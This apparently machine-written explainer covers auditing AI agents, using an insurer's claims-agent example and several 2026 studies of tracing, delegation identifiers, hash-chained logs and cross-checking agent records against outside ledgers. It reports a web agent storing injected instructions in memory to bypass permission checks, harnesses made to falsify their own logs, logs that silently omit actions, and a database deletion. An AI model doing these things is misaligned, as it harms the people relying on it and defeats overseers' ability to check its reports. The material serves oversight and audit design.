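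The right value for "can anyone undo it" also depends on the date. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the API would now be recoverable for 48 hours. Replit (2025) had introduced seven-day retention for deleted databases in October 2025, with restoration on request. Data deleted by the same command could therefore be recoverable one month but not the month before. A plain "irreversible" would have been misleading in both the Railway and Replit cases, so it seems best for the record to state the recovery route and deadline that applied at the time, with their source.

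Restoring one system can also leave its records inconsistent with another's. While PocketOS was running on its old backup, its newest customers were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected sorting this out to take weeks.

### Changes that outlast the run

A deleted database gets noticed quickly. Other changes can sit unnoticed after the agent has stopped, and affect what happens weeks later.

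Memory is one example. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by Deep Shah and Nehal Kathrotia, cites a study in which a web agent read a manipulated product page and saved its hidden instructions to memory. The agent later recalled them on other websites, and this bypassed its permission checks. An auditor who looked only at the later run would not see why the agent was acting strangely.

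Even without an attacker, an agent that merges old notes can keep a claim but lose the limits on it. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. The insurer's agent might turn "the handler waived the second signature for this payment" into "payments don't need a second signature". Storing a label with each note to show its authority eliminated the unauthorised actions that followed. As well as each note's source and date, the insurer should record the wording that the note replaced, as it would for any other state change.

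The claims agent could leave other lasting changes behind, depending on its permissions:

- It shares a folder of photographs with the repair firm. The firm may open nothing that day, but it can keep coming back until somebody removes the permission.
- It raises its own timeout setting from 30 seconds to 300, and every later run behaves differently.
- It schedules a weekly job to pay the repair firm's invoices. Each payment has a new run identifier, and possibly a different account, so a search for the original run won't find it.
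- It closes the claim, and the claims system automatically writes to the policyholder, recalculates her discount and cancels a surveyor's visit. The trace contains one call, and the other systems may record "system" as the author of everything that followed.

Connecting these effects to the agent requires the later entries to carry the identifier of the change that caused them. Systems that the insurer may not have built would have to record that identifier. If they don't, the insurer could include permissions, settings and scheduled jobs in its before-and-after snapshots and apply the closed-world rule to them. This would catch the new weekly job on the day the agent created it, but not a letter that another company's software sent a week later.

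### Recording every transfer of state

Shah and Kathrotia argue that the record should cover more than tool calls, because many failures happen when the harness moves information from one place to another. They describe four stores: the model's working context, the session history, the agent's memory, and the outside environment. The harness would write a record whenever it made one of eight kinds of transfer.

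| Transfer | What moves | What the record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A tool's result enters the context | Source, labels, hash, and the call that produced it |
| Context assembly | The harness loads rules, tool descriptions and memories | Hashes of each, and why it admitted each memory |
| Compaction | The harness shortens the conversation | Identifiers and user constraints that it kept or dropped |
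| Memory write | The agent saves a note | Source, authority, writer, and the result of any check |
| Consolidation | The harness merges notes | Sources, and the older notes it replaced |
| Action | The agent changes something outside | Tool, arguments, approval, and how often that approval has led to an action |
| Rollback | The harness restores an earlier state | Identifiers of the restored snapshots, and effects that had already taken place |
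| Delegation | The agent passes work to a sub-agent | Task, permissions, and the result returned |

All eight would share a format with six groups of fields: the transfer, including its time and the hash of the previous record; the component that acted and its authority; the inputs; the outputs; the checks performed and any constraints still in force; and, for actions and rollbacks, the identifiers of the snapshots involved. The harness could write these records as spans in its existing tracing software.

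The count of how often an approval has led to an action is directly relevant to the double payment. Shah and Kathrotia cite research showing that when an agent retries or resumes after a crash, one human approval can authorise several executions, because each attempt gets a fresh single-use token. Every token is valid, so nothing looks wrong. The remedy is for the system that issues the approvals to keep a lasting count. If the claims handler had approved one payment of £1,840, that count would have reached two at 14:05:41.

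#### When a rollback is incomplete

The proposal differs most from an ordinary trace in how it handles rollback. Removing a step from the conversation doesn't cancel a payment or recall an email, so the record has to list the effects that the rollback couldn't undo. After a rollback, the environment, the session's history and the agent's memory may also reflect different points in time, as PocketOS's database and Stripe's records did.

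The server that runs the model may also hold a less obvious leftover, a key-value cache, which stores the results of processing earlier text so that the server doesn't have to process it again. Suppose the agent reads a forged letter, the harness detects it, and the harness goes back to the step before. If the server still holds the cache from the abandoned steps, the letter may influence the next decision even though its text is no longer in the request. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of seven families of open-weight models in which a retained cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Rebuilding the cache corrected all 25.

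Shah and Kathrotia expect this mainly in services that keep a session open across the abandoned steps. They would tie each restored snapshot to an identifier for the cache, so that an auditor could check whether the two matched. The insurer uses a model that another company hosts, and such companies often don't reveal their caches. If this one doesn't, the harness could record only that the cache's state was unknown.

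#### What they measured

Shah and Kathrotia built the recording software and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. They inserted faults into half of them, including replayed approvals, incomplete rollbacks and constraints lost in compaction.

| Record | Faulty runs detected, of 120 | Normal runs wrongly flagged, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 28 | 42 |
| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 |
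| Transfer records | 118 | 0 |

The transfer records also identified the step that caused the fault in 98.3% of the faulty runs. This fell to 48.3% without the links between inputs and outputs, and to 65.0% without the approval and cache fields. The median time to write a record was between 12.5 and 22.1 microseconds for most types, and 81.6 microseconds for compaction records. These times exclude any check that needs a language model, such as checking whether a summary has kept a constraint but reworded it.

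The detection results are less impressive than they look because Shah and Kathrotia chose both the faults and the fields, and several faults correspond closely to a field that the other logs lack. For example, a replayed approval is hard to detect from a log that has no count of executions. The test therefore shows that these fields are sufficient to detect these faults, but it doesn't measure how often such faults occur or how useful the records would be to an auditor after a real incident. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that broader testing is still needed on live production work and on agents that operate web pages and desktops.

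The proposed format also includes no transaction number from the target. After the double payment, a record in this format would show one approval used twice, but the insurer would still have to open the ledger to learn that P-7741 was the payment that stood.

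## How do separate records become an answer that an outsider can check?

In the double payment, the trace and the ledger each recorded a different part of what happened. To combine such records, someone must first work out which entries concern the same action. An outsider then needs a way to check the result without repeating the whole investigation.

### Joining entries about the same action

The most reliable way to match entries is a correlation identifier, a value that several systems write into their logs for the same action. A single value rarely reaches every system, so an investigator often has to follow a chain of them. For the email to the repair firm, the chain might look like this:

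| Record | Identifier shared with the row above | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Harness's entry for the run | None | Run 318, which the claims handler started |
| Model's tool call | Run 318 | Call `call_Rk81`, with the recipient that the model asked for |
| Mail tool's entry | `call_Rk81` | Message m-5520 |
| Mail gateway's log | m-5520 | The actual recipient, and acceptance at 14:02:13 |

If the mail tool doesn't record `call_Rk81`, the investigator has to match the email by recipient and time. Matching by time is unreliable on a busy system. Suppose the agent sends an email every 30 seconds on average, and the clocks of the harness and the gateway can differ by up to a minute either way. The matching gateway entry could then be anywhere in a two-minute window that contains about four other emails. The recipient narrows this down, unless the agent wrote to the same repair firm about several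 claims that morning.

Even a perfect match between records doesn't show who took the action or on whose behalf. If the claims agent and two employees send mail from one shared mailbox, the gateway's log identifies only the mailbox. The log should record both the agent's identity and that of the person it was acting for.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing standards could supply both. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Each agent gets exactly one identifier and uses a short-lived credential to prove that it is entitled to that identifier. The draft advises against fixed API keys, the password-like strings that software often sends with its requests, partly because a key doesn't identify who is using it.

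To use the payment system, the agent presents an access token from the authorization server. One field of the token identifies the agent and another identifies the person who delegated the job. If the payment system logs both fields, an auditor can identify both parties without relying on the harness. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging a token's identifier or hash rather than the token itself, which a thief could reuse.

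Many agents call their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for these requests. Each request has an ID that pairs it with its reply, but this ID doesn't connect the request to entries in other systems. Software can also include a trace identifier in a message's optional metadata. If both sides support this, a tool's operator can link its own spans to the insurer's trace, but the trace identifier won't show who authorised the call.

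Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 observability*, a proposal for agents that run on the Kubernetes platform, would send the identifier of the user who delegated authority alongside the trace identifier. This would help join separate records, but if any program along the way can rewrite the user identifier, it is only a hint about who delegated the job.

### Seven minimum fields, and what they leave out

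The July 2026 version of the IETF draft lists seven things that an audit event must record. For the payment to the policyholder, they might look like this:

| Required field | Entry for the payment |
|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | Claims agent |
| Person or system the agent acts for, if any | Claims handler |
| Resource or tool | Payment system |
| Action requested, and the authorization decision | Create payment, allowed |
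| Time, and a correlation identifier | 14:05:02, request r-88 |
| Any security assessment or risk state that influenced the decision | Normal |
| Later revocation or other remediation, and its cause | None |

These fields cover who acted, for whom and whether a system allowed it, but not the amount or the payee. A payment of £1,840 to the policyholder and one of £18,400 to a stranger could produce entries that differ only in the time and the request number.

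*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* makes this criticism of the draft's successor, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The IETF's working group on workload identity adopted the original draft and had replaced it with this version by 9 September 2026. The first version of the successor still requires records to include the action, but not the arguments that determine its effect. By contrast, in its list of risks for agentic applications, the software security organisation OWASP asks developers to log those arguments.

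The draft is about identity and permission, and its seven fields are only the minimum. It also describes transaction tokens, which can include details such as the amount and can't be used if someone changes those details. The payment system may therefore have the right information at the right moment without being required to log it. The draft is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

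Munoz (2026) points out in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* that the draft doesn't define a format for the record either, and proposes a signed record called a Permit. Before a request goes out, software hashes the body of the authorised request and stores the hash in the Permit. A second record holds the hash of the request that the software actually sent. If the payment order changed from £1,840 to £18,400 in between, the two hashes would differ.

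Matching hashes show that nothing changed, but they don't reveal the amount, so the insurer would also have to keep the request. The basic hash doesn't cover the address the request was sent to. Munoz, who works for a company called Keel API, submitted the proposal as an individual draft. The reference implementation doesn't yet fill in one of the seven required fields, the person the agent acted for.

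### Following a delegation across several traces

Even a complete set of traces may not show which actions belonged to the same job. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) defines a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a person or service to an agent. One delegation can lead to many runs, sub-agents and retries, each with its own trace, and a single trace can contain actions taken under more than one delegation.

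In one example, an agent takes five actions for the same user within a short time. It reads a document, searches a sales channel in the messaging program Slack, reads another document, posts a draft summary to the channel and writes a report. Each action has its own trace. Grouping the actions by time gives one job, grouping them by tool gives two, and grouping them by trace gives five, and the logs don't show which count is right.

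Mishra and Sharad state this as a proposition. Let *E* be the recorded events, *R*<sub>causal</sub> the links between them, and attr the events' recorded attributes, such as the user and the tool. Let *R*<sub>auth</sub> be the true assignment of events to delegations. If the attributes don't include the delegation, a different assignment, *R*′<sub>auth</sub>, also fits the same (*E*, *R*<sub>causal</sub>, attr), because moving an event from one delegation to another changes nothing in the log.

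The first example in their paper doesn't illustrate this, but the proposition doesn't depend on the example. It compares grouping six events by trace with grouping them by tool, but each trace contains all the events from one tool and no others, so the two groupings are identical.

Giving each session an identifier is an obvious remedy, but Mishra and Sharad give three reasons why it falls short. Sub-agents on different systems start separate sessions, retries can start more, and a flat list of sessions doesn't show which delegation led to which. They propose sending every tool call through a gateway that does four things:

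- It creates an identifier for each delegation and ties it to an authenticated person or service.
- It attaches that identifier to every call, and links a sub-agent's delegation to its parent.
- It translates each tool's operations into a small shared vocabulary: read, write, share and invoke.
- It marks a call as "unknown" if the call arrives without a delegation.

If the claims agent hands the postcode search to a sub-agent, one query for the handler's delegation and everything beneath it would return both agents' actions. The "unknown" mark is useful because an empty field could mean that nobody delegated the job or that the software lost the identifier.

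Mishra and Sharad, who work at Cisco's log-analysis business Splunk, tested this mainly in a simulation with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. In two of its three workflows, the median delegation broke into 35 or 55 groups of events with no causal link between them. One baseline method for regrouping the events recovered a median of only 6% of a delegation's events in one of those workflows and 4% in the other. The other two baselines recovered all of them in the median case but left much more doubt about which events belonged together. Their median ambiguity scores ranged from 130 to over 100,000, compared with 1 for the gateway's identifiers.

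The gateway labels each event with the answer, so the score of 1 isn't really a finding. The simulation measures how badly the alternatives do on data that Mishra and Sharad designed to be difficult. It also sent only about 80% of tool calls through the gateway. A call that bypasses the gateway leaves no entry there, so an investigator could run the query and not realise that the resulting list was incomplete.

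Passing on the requester's identity can prevent harm as well as explain it. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) simulated office workflows with ten language models. In one workflow, an agent asked a specialist agent for information on someone's behalf. Restricted information reached a person who wasn't entitled to it in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but it never did. After the researchers changed the software to pass the requester's permissions along with the task, none of 20 new runs leaked restricted information.

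An auditor may have to join entries by customer as well as by delegation. In another of their workflows, several service agents could each compensate the same customer, subject to their own limits and a shared cap. The total exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, yet an auditor who checked each payment separately could have found every one permissible.

### Five things that an auditor needs

Once the entries are joined, somebody has to decide whether they are sufficient. Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five dimensions and give two metrics for each, one for whether the evidence exists and one for how useful it is.

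| Dimension | Question | First metric | Second metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record | Share of required fields recoverable for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases observed, such as retries and approvals | Amount of the run left unobserved |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | Share of policies that the record can decide | Time from violation to verdict |
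| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility | Average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Level from 0 (no protection) to 3 (signed) | Time and computing power needed to verify it |

A run counts as auditable if it meets thresholds on seven of these ten metrics. The other three (time to a verdict, length of the chain and cost of verification) measure only how hard the audit is. Nian and colleagues leave the thresholds to each deployment, so "auditable" can mean different things at two insurers unless both publish their thresholds.

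The insurer can't calculate the first metric from the agent's log alone, because the calculation requires the total number of actions, which that log may not show. If the agent's log lists 40 emails, the score appears to be 100%. But if the mail gateway's log contains 43 emails from the agent, the score is 40 out of 43, or 93%.

The dimensions also depend on one another. An auditor can't check a policy against an action that nobody recorded, and none of the first four scores means much if somebody could have edited the record.

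#### A policy with three fields

Nian and colleagues show that a policy is undecidable if no relevant entry contains a field the policy requires. Suppose the insurer requires a person to approve any payment over £1,000 before the agent orders it. To check this, an auditor needs the time of the order, which every audit entry has, as well as the amount, the approver and the time of approval.

| Amount | Approver | Time of approval | Verdict |
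|---|---|---|---|
| £1,840 | Claims handler | Two minutes before the order | Complies |
| £1,840 | Claims handler | Five minutes after the order | Violates |
| £1,840 | Claims handler | Missing | Undecidable |
| Missing | Nobody, according to a complete log of approvals | Not applicable | Undecidable |
| £400 | Missing | Missing | Complies, because the rule doesn't apply |

If the insurer's software never stores the time of approval, every payment over £1,000 that has an approver ends up like the one in the third row. Other rules may also depend on that time. If three of the insurer's eight payment rules do, leaving out the field lowers the share of rules that can be decided from 100% to 62.5%.

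The £400 payment shows that a rule that generally needs a field can sometimes be applied without it. An insurer with an incomplete log should therefore check which payments it can still clear before it treats the whole month as uncheckable.

### From a general statement to a claim that records can settle

An outsider usually starts with a sentence, not a set of metrics. A company might state that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this sentence as it stands, because it doesn't specify a period or the records that would count. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things:

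1. The policy, including its version.
2. The actions and the period that the claim covers.
3. The records needed, who writes each of them, and that an auditor can obtain them.
4. The rule for reaching a verdict.

The company and the auditor should agree on the criteria before they look at the records, so that neither can adjust the test to fit the result. The idea comes from professional assurance, in which a practitioner first asks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained.

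An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that even one action broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records include every action in scope, and each action complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

A claim is much harder to support than to contradict. One bad email can contradict a claim about a thousand, but to support the claim an auditor has to account for all thousand, including any that the agent's own log may have left out. Under the rule, the verdict also doesn't depend on how serious or frequent the exceptions are. A company with one exception in 10,000 emails gets the same verdict as a company with 5,000 exceptions, so an answer should give the numbers as well as the verdict.

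#### The March emails

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* illustrates the method with an invented company whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The company's general statement about approval becomes the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the company in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under that policy, a signed-in person must approve a grant before the agent sends the email, and the grant must name the recipient and include the attachment's hash.

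Three records are relevant to the claim. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries. The case then goes through five states of the evidence.

| State | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings, which let it email any domain and include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable |
| B | Three logs that agree about one email, tx-19 | This email complied |
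| C | A confirmation in the agent's interface for another email, tx-23, but no grant | The March claim is contradicted |
| D | An email, tx-31, with no grant reference or correlation identifier, and no server log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E | Four emails in the gateway's log but only three in the agent's | Undecidable for the fourth email |

The settings in state A show what the agent could do, but not what it sent. In state B, the authorization server logged the user's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged delivery to the same recipient, with the same attachment hash, at 10:02:15. These records are enough to check one email, but the auditor would have to match every other delivery in March the same way before she could call the claim supported.

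The verdict in state C depends on the authorization server's log being complete for the time when somebody could have issued a grant. If the log is complete and shows no grant for tx-23, none existed. In state D, the company lost the server's log for the relevant hour when it moved its storage. A grant may have existed, so the auditor should not report a violation, but should report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

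In state E, the agent's log has valid signatures but doesn't contain the fourth email. The agent may have sent it by another route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account. Another drawback of shared accounts is that the auditor can't tell which of these happened, but probably could have if the gateway had recorded which program sent the email.

The rewritten claim is narrower than the company's original sentence because it leaves out emails without attachments and allows one approval to cover a batch. The March claim could therefore be supported even if the agent had sent hundreds of unapproved emails without attachments. A company that publishes the verdict should publish the exact claim next to it, and readers should check what the claim excludes.

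#### Why a confirmation isn't a grant

The email in state C is the most instructive because somebody apparently clicked "confirm". The user's account confirmed it at 15:40:05 on 6 March, and the gateway delivered it to a press address. A manager might reasonably ask why this doesn't count as approval.

The agent's own interface wrote the confirmation, so that evidence comes from the software under examination. A grant comes from a separate server, which has checked the user's identity. The grants that P-7 requires also name the recipient and the attachment, so an auditor can compare them with what the gateway delivered. Kasselman and colleagues' draft likewise forbids agents from treating a confirmation in their own interface as sufficient authorization. After the user clicks, the agent should send a request to the authorization server, which could, for example, notify the user on their phone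 to approve or refuse.

This doesn't make every grant good evidence. Access tokens usually work for many transactions, so a grant might record only that the agent may send email. Such a grant wouldn't satisfy P-7, and neither would one the agent had obtained for itself. Kasselman and colleagues also acknowledge that the phone notification standard doesn't fit well when an agent needs approval partway through a job, and that more design work may be needed.

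Neither record shows what the user understood. Asking for approval of each action may not be safer, because people who see dozens of requests a day may start approving them without reading them. P-7 lets someone approve several documents for one recipient at once, and the auditor can still check that approval.

An "approved" status in some later system is weaker evidence than either. In another of Ma and colleagues' simulations, agents passed along information about a proposed discount. In one run, a finance manager had said he was inclined to support an 18% discount, but the pricing committee hadn't approved it. A summary left out this qualification, the sales database then listed the request as reviewed, and the final email to the customer described the discount as approved. The final email misstated the discount's approval or submission status in 38 of 150 runs. Errors in the approval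 status most often first appeared in the sales database's status field.

#### Applying the method to the insurer

The insurer could use the same method for its payments. Suppose it claims that every payment the agent made in November fell within a grant naming the payee, the amount and the number of payments. The claims handler's grant covers one payment of £1,840, but the ledger contains two, P-7741 and P-7742. If the log of grants is complete, the extra payment contradicts the claim. The payment system reversed P-7742 the next morning, which affects the cost but not whether the claim is true.

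Nobody has tested how well the method works. The March records are invented, and no agent ran. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proposes a test in which researchers would plant known violations in complete records, delete some fields or whole logs, and then count how often auditors reached the right verdict and how long they took. It would be particularly useful to know how often auditors reported a violation when the correct answer was "undecidable". The method also doesn't yet cover chains of agents that delegate to one another, or rules about meaning, such as a ban on disclosing identifying information. The neighbour's question doesn't depend on a rule about meaning because it involves a specific telephone number.

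### Can anyone get the right answer from a trace?

The best evidence here on reading traces comes from tests of language models, not people. Ma and colleagues gave four models 100 traces from their simulations, 44 of which contained a known failure. All four used a fixed report format that required every finding to say where the failure happened and cite specific steps in the trace. For comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol also reviewed the same traces and reported its findings in free text.

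| Model and format | Known failures found, of 44 | Findings reported | Findings whose citations led to a real step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed format | 44 | 81 | 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, fixed format | 44 | 85 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.6, fixed format | 41 | 73 | 70 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning, fixed format | 18 | 28 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, free text | 43 | 87 | 42 |

The format barely changed how many failures GPT-5.6 Sol found, but it greatly affected whether somebody else could check the findings, since more than half of the free-text findings lacked citations that anyone could follow. Ma and colleagues conclude that the format matters and not the model. They seem right about the format, but Grok missed 26 of the 44 failures in the same format, so the choice of model clearly matters too.

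A citation may lead to a real step and still not support the finding. The researchers assessed support separately, and an insurer would have to do the same. GPT-5.6 Sol also reported problems in 33 of the 56 traces without a planted failure, though some of these may be real problems rather than false alarms.

The models also had more information than an outsider usually has. They received the messages, tool calls and results, along with the company's policies and permissions. Somebody investigating the insurer might have an incomplete trace and no copy of the policy. The results support using a model to find relevant entries, provided it cites each one and a person checks the citations. They don't show how well a compliance officer would do with the same traces, with or without a model's help.

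### Writing the answer

The neighbour needs a direct answer in plain language, along with what the answer covers, the entries behind it and what the insurer couldn't find out. The insurer could send the reply below, whose details are invented. The example assumes that the mail gateway recorded the second email only as "failed", and that the handler confirmed the first email in the agent's interface.

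> Yes, the repair firm has your telephone number. Our claims agent, which is an AI system, emailed it to the firm at 2.02 pm on 12 November 2025 so that the firm could arrange to inspect your flat. Our mail archive has a copy of that email, m-5520, which contains your number, and our mail gateway's log shows that the firm's server accepted it. The company that hosts the AI model also received your number, because the agent read it in a claim file. The agent's own log, under run 318, shows that the file went to that company. Our mail gateway's log also shows that a second email containing your number, m-5523, failed. It was addressed to a company that dries out buildings, and we could not find out whether that company's mail server received your number before the email failed, because our log does not record that detail. We also do not know whether anyone at the repair firm has read the first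 email or passed your number on. One of our claims handlers confirmed that email before the agent sent it, but we cannot tell whether the handler noticed your number. We checked every email that the agent sent about this claim from 12 to 30 November, and the information that it sent to the AI model on 12 November. We did not check phone calls or letters from our staff. If you think any of this is wrong, or want us to ask the repair firm to delete your number, please contact our data protection officer and quote run 318.

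The letter mentions the company that hosts the model even though the neighbour asked only about the repair firm. A bare "yes" would have been accurate but could have left her thinking that nobody else had received her number. The letter doesn't identify the policyholder or the 12 customers named in the email, and she doesn't need their details to understand the answer.

An auditor could receive a longer version based on the same entries, with the policy version, the attempted recipients and the hash of the archived message. She could use the message numbers to find the email in the archive and the gateway's log, neither of which the agent controls. She could check the claim about the company that hosts the model only against the agent's own log.

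## Can the record be trusted when the agent's own software wrote it?

One fact in the neighbour's letter, that the claim file went to the company that hosts the model, comes entirely from the agent's own log. The harness wrote that log, and an auditor would be investigating the harness too. An insurer might call its logs "tamper-proof", which usually means that cryptography protects the stored entries. This protection can show that nobody has changed an entry since the harness wrote it (integrity), but the log alone can't show whether the harness recorded every relevant action (completeness).

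### How a hash chain protects stored entries

Nian and colleagues grade log protection from 0 to 3. At level 0, people with access can change entries without detection. Level 1 is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be deleted or reordered. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds digital signatures, which let an outsider check the entries without relying on the system that produced them.

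In a hash chain, every entry contains the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, calculates the hash of entry *i* like this:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = SHA-256(*h*<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ *i* ‖ *m*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *m*<sub>i</sub> is the entry's content in a fixed format, ‖ means that the software joins the parts end to end, and *h*<sub>0</sub> is an agreed starting value. These are four entries from the claims run, with invented hashes shortened to four characters:

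| *i* | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched earlier claims, 50 rows returned | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Emailed the repair firm, message m-5520 | 3fa1 | b07c |
| 3 | Closed claim 4471 | b07c | 92de |
| 4 | Ordered a payment of £1,840 | 92de | 5c48 |

Suppose somebody later changes the recipient in entry 2 to the insurer's own surveyor. The result of a check depends on what else they change:

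- If they change only the content, the recalculated hash is e613, which doesn't match the stored b07c. The check fails at entry 2.
- If they also store e613 as entry 2's hash, entry 3 still contains b07c as the previous hash. The check fails at entry 3.
- If they recalculate entries 3 and 4 as well, every link matches and the check passes. The only sign of the edit is that the last hash is now 0d97 and used to be 5c48.

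The last hash depends on every entry before it, so a copy of 5c48 held by somebody else, called a checkpoint, is enough to expose the rewritten chain. *aiAuthZ* lets operators fetch the latest hash and save it in an external append-only store, and acknowledges that only such a copy can expose a rewrite of the whole table by someone with privileged access. Without a checkpoint, somebody could also delete entry 4 and leave a valid chain of three.

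A checkpoint protects only the entries made before it. If the insurer sends one every hour on the hour, somebody could rewrite the entry for the 14:02 email until 15:00.

Anyone who can write to the log can recalculate a hash chain, because the chain uses no secret. A valid signature requires a private key, so an intruder without the key can't forge replacement entries. But the team that runs the harness may well hold the key, and then the signature doesn't protect the log from that team.

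Hash chaining adds little processing time. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts tool controls in the kernel of an operating system, reports 0.73 microseconds for each hash-chained entry. A chain also doesn't require the insurer to keep personal data forever. The hashes in *aiAuthZ* cover a fingerprint of the content, so an operator can make the content unrecoverable and the chain will still verify, with the erasure recorded as a new entry.

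### Why a valid chain can be incomplete

If the harness never writes the entry for the email, the other three entries form an ordinary chain with consecutive numbers and valid signatures. A checkpoint doesn't help, because the outside party would hold the last hash of the same incomplete chain.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves this. Suppose the insurer claims that every email the agent sent in November had a grant, and an auditor has only the agent's log.

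1. Consider two possible versions of November. In one, the agent sent two emails, both with grants. In the other, it sent the same two and a third without a grant, which the harness didn't log.
2. The log is identical in both versions, including its hashes and signatures.
3. Any rule that reads only this log must give the same verdict in both.
4. "Supported" would be wrong in the version with three emails, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the version with two.
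5. A sound rule, meaning one that never returns either of those verdicts wrongly, must therefore return "undecidable".

Better cryptography doesn't solve this problem, because signatures and checkpoints cover only the entries that the harness submitted. Likewise, if only the agent's interface recorded that somebody approved an email, the records could be exactly the same even if nobody did.

The proof assumes that the agent and the team running it may leave out actions but never invent them. It also assumes that independent systems accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited team can't alter those records. The proof's conclusion against the log would still hold if the agent or team could invent actions, because omissions alone are enough to establish it. But some findings of violation would be weaker, since an email that appears only in the agent's log might never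 have been sent. In practice, the assumption that independent systems keep accurate records is probably less likely to hold, because mail gateways lose logs too.

The gateway's log lets the auditor tell the two versions of November apart, because it would list two emails in one and three in the other. The third entry shows that a third email went out, but she still needs a complete log of grants to show that nobody authorised it. To support the insurer's claim, she would also need evidence that the agent couldn't send email without going through the gateway.

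Financial auditors find missing entries by starting from a third party's confirmation and looking for the matching entry in a company's books. To find invented entries, they start from the books and look for outside evidence. An auditor of agents likewise needs to compare the agent's logs with outside records in both directions.

### How much readers notice

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a careful reader could spot a false or incomplete log from the log itself. The study used five harnesses for coding agents and fourteen tasks, eight based on production incidents and six taken from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair problems. Each harness attempted each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5, for a total of 140 runs. The researchers repeated all 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and ran three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5 for another 84.

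The readers were three language models and panels of human volunteers. They received the harness's record, the failing test's output from before the run, and the code changes at the end. To test whether readers noticed alterations, the researchers copied 115 records and removed, changed or invented one item in each. Readers judged one record at a time.

| Reader | Named the fault correctly | Called an altered record altered | Called an unaltered record altered |
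|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The models identified the fault in at most 17% of runs when they had only the final code. Harness records are useful for finding out what went wrong, even if the percentages in the table are somewhat too high (human graders were stricter than the models that marked the answers).

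Readers were much worse at noticing alterations. Gemini caught the most, but only by also flagging two in five of the unaltered records. Even at Sonnet's 5% false-alarm rate, most alerts would be wrong at an insurer where alterations are rare. The researchers had checked that a strong model couldn't tell the altered copies from the originals side by side, so readers might do better with clumsier changes.

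Missing entries were even harder to detect. The researchers asked two of the models directly whether certain records were faithful. Sonnet rejected 7 of the 14 records that lacked one of the agent's replies, and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 faithful ones, so it rejected faithful records more often than incomplete ones.

The models also overestimated how much of their evidence was corroborated. The study counted a citation as corroborated if it pointed to anything other than the agent's own words, a lenient standard because it accepts tool output that the harness itself recorded. Only 69% of Sonnet's citations, 41% of Gemini's and 48% of DeepSeek's met it. The models' own estimates were higher by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points, respectively. Requiring a model to cite steps in a trace, as Ma and colleagues did, makes its findings easier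 to check against the trace, but doesn't make the trace independent of the agent's software.

### What a second record revealed

Dai and colleagues also kept a ledger outside the harness. One part logged every request to the model and every reply, and the other logged the programs that ran and the files that changed. A short program then compared the ledger with the harness's record in both directions.

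In one test, researchers gave the harness aider a hash chain over its own record and made it falsify that record in 28 runs, leaving out a reply in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but comparing the record with the ledger exposed every falsification. *Auditable Claims* cites this result from an earlier version of the study, and it still holds in the current version.

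The GPT-5.5 runs were the closest test to a real audit, because the researchers fixed the comparison rules before those records existed. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. On the DeepSeek runs, it found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers added exemptions for text that harnesses themselves legitimately write. They wrote some of those exemptions after seeing the records.

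It also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and asks again, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this fault or one similar to it, 19 of the 28 SWE-agent records from GPT-5.5 runs lacked tool calls that the model had made. Everything in those records was true, and a reader could not tell that anything was missing. Across 365 unaltered records, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. An auditor should therefore expect omissions even where nobody has a motive for them. At the insurer, a harness with this fault could fail to record the agent's attempt to order a payment above its limit.

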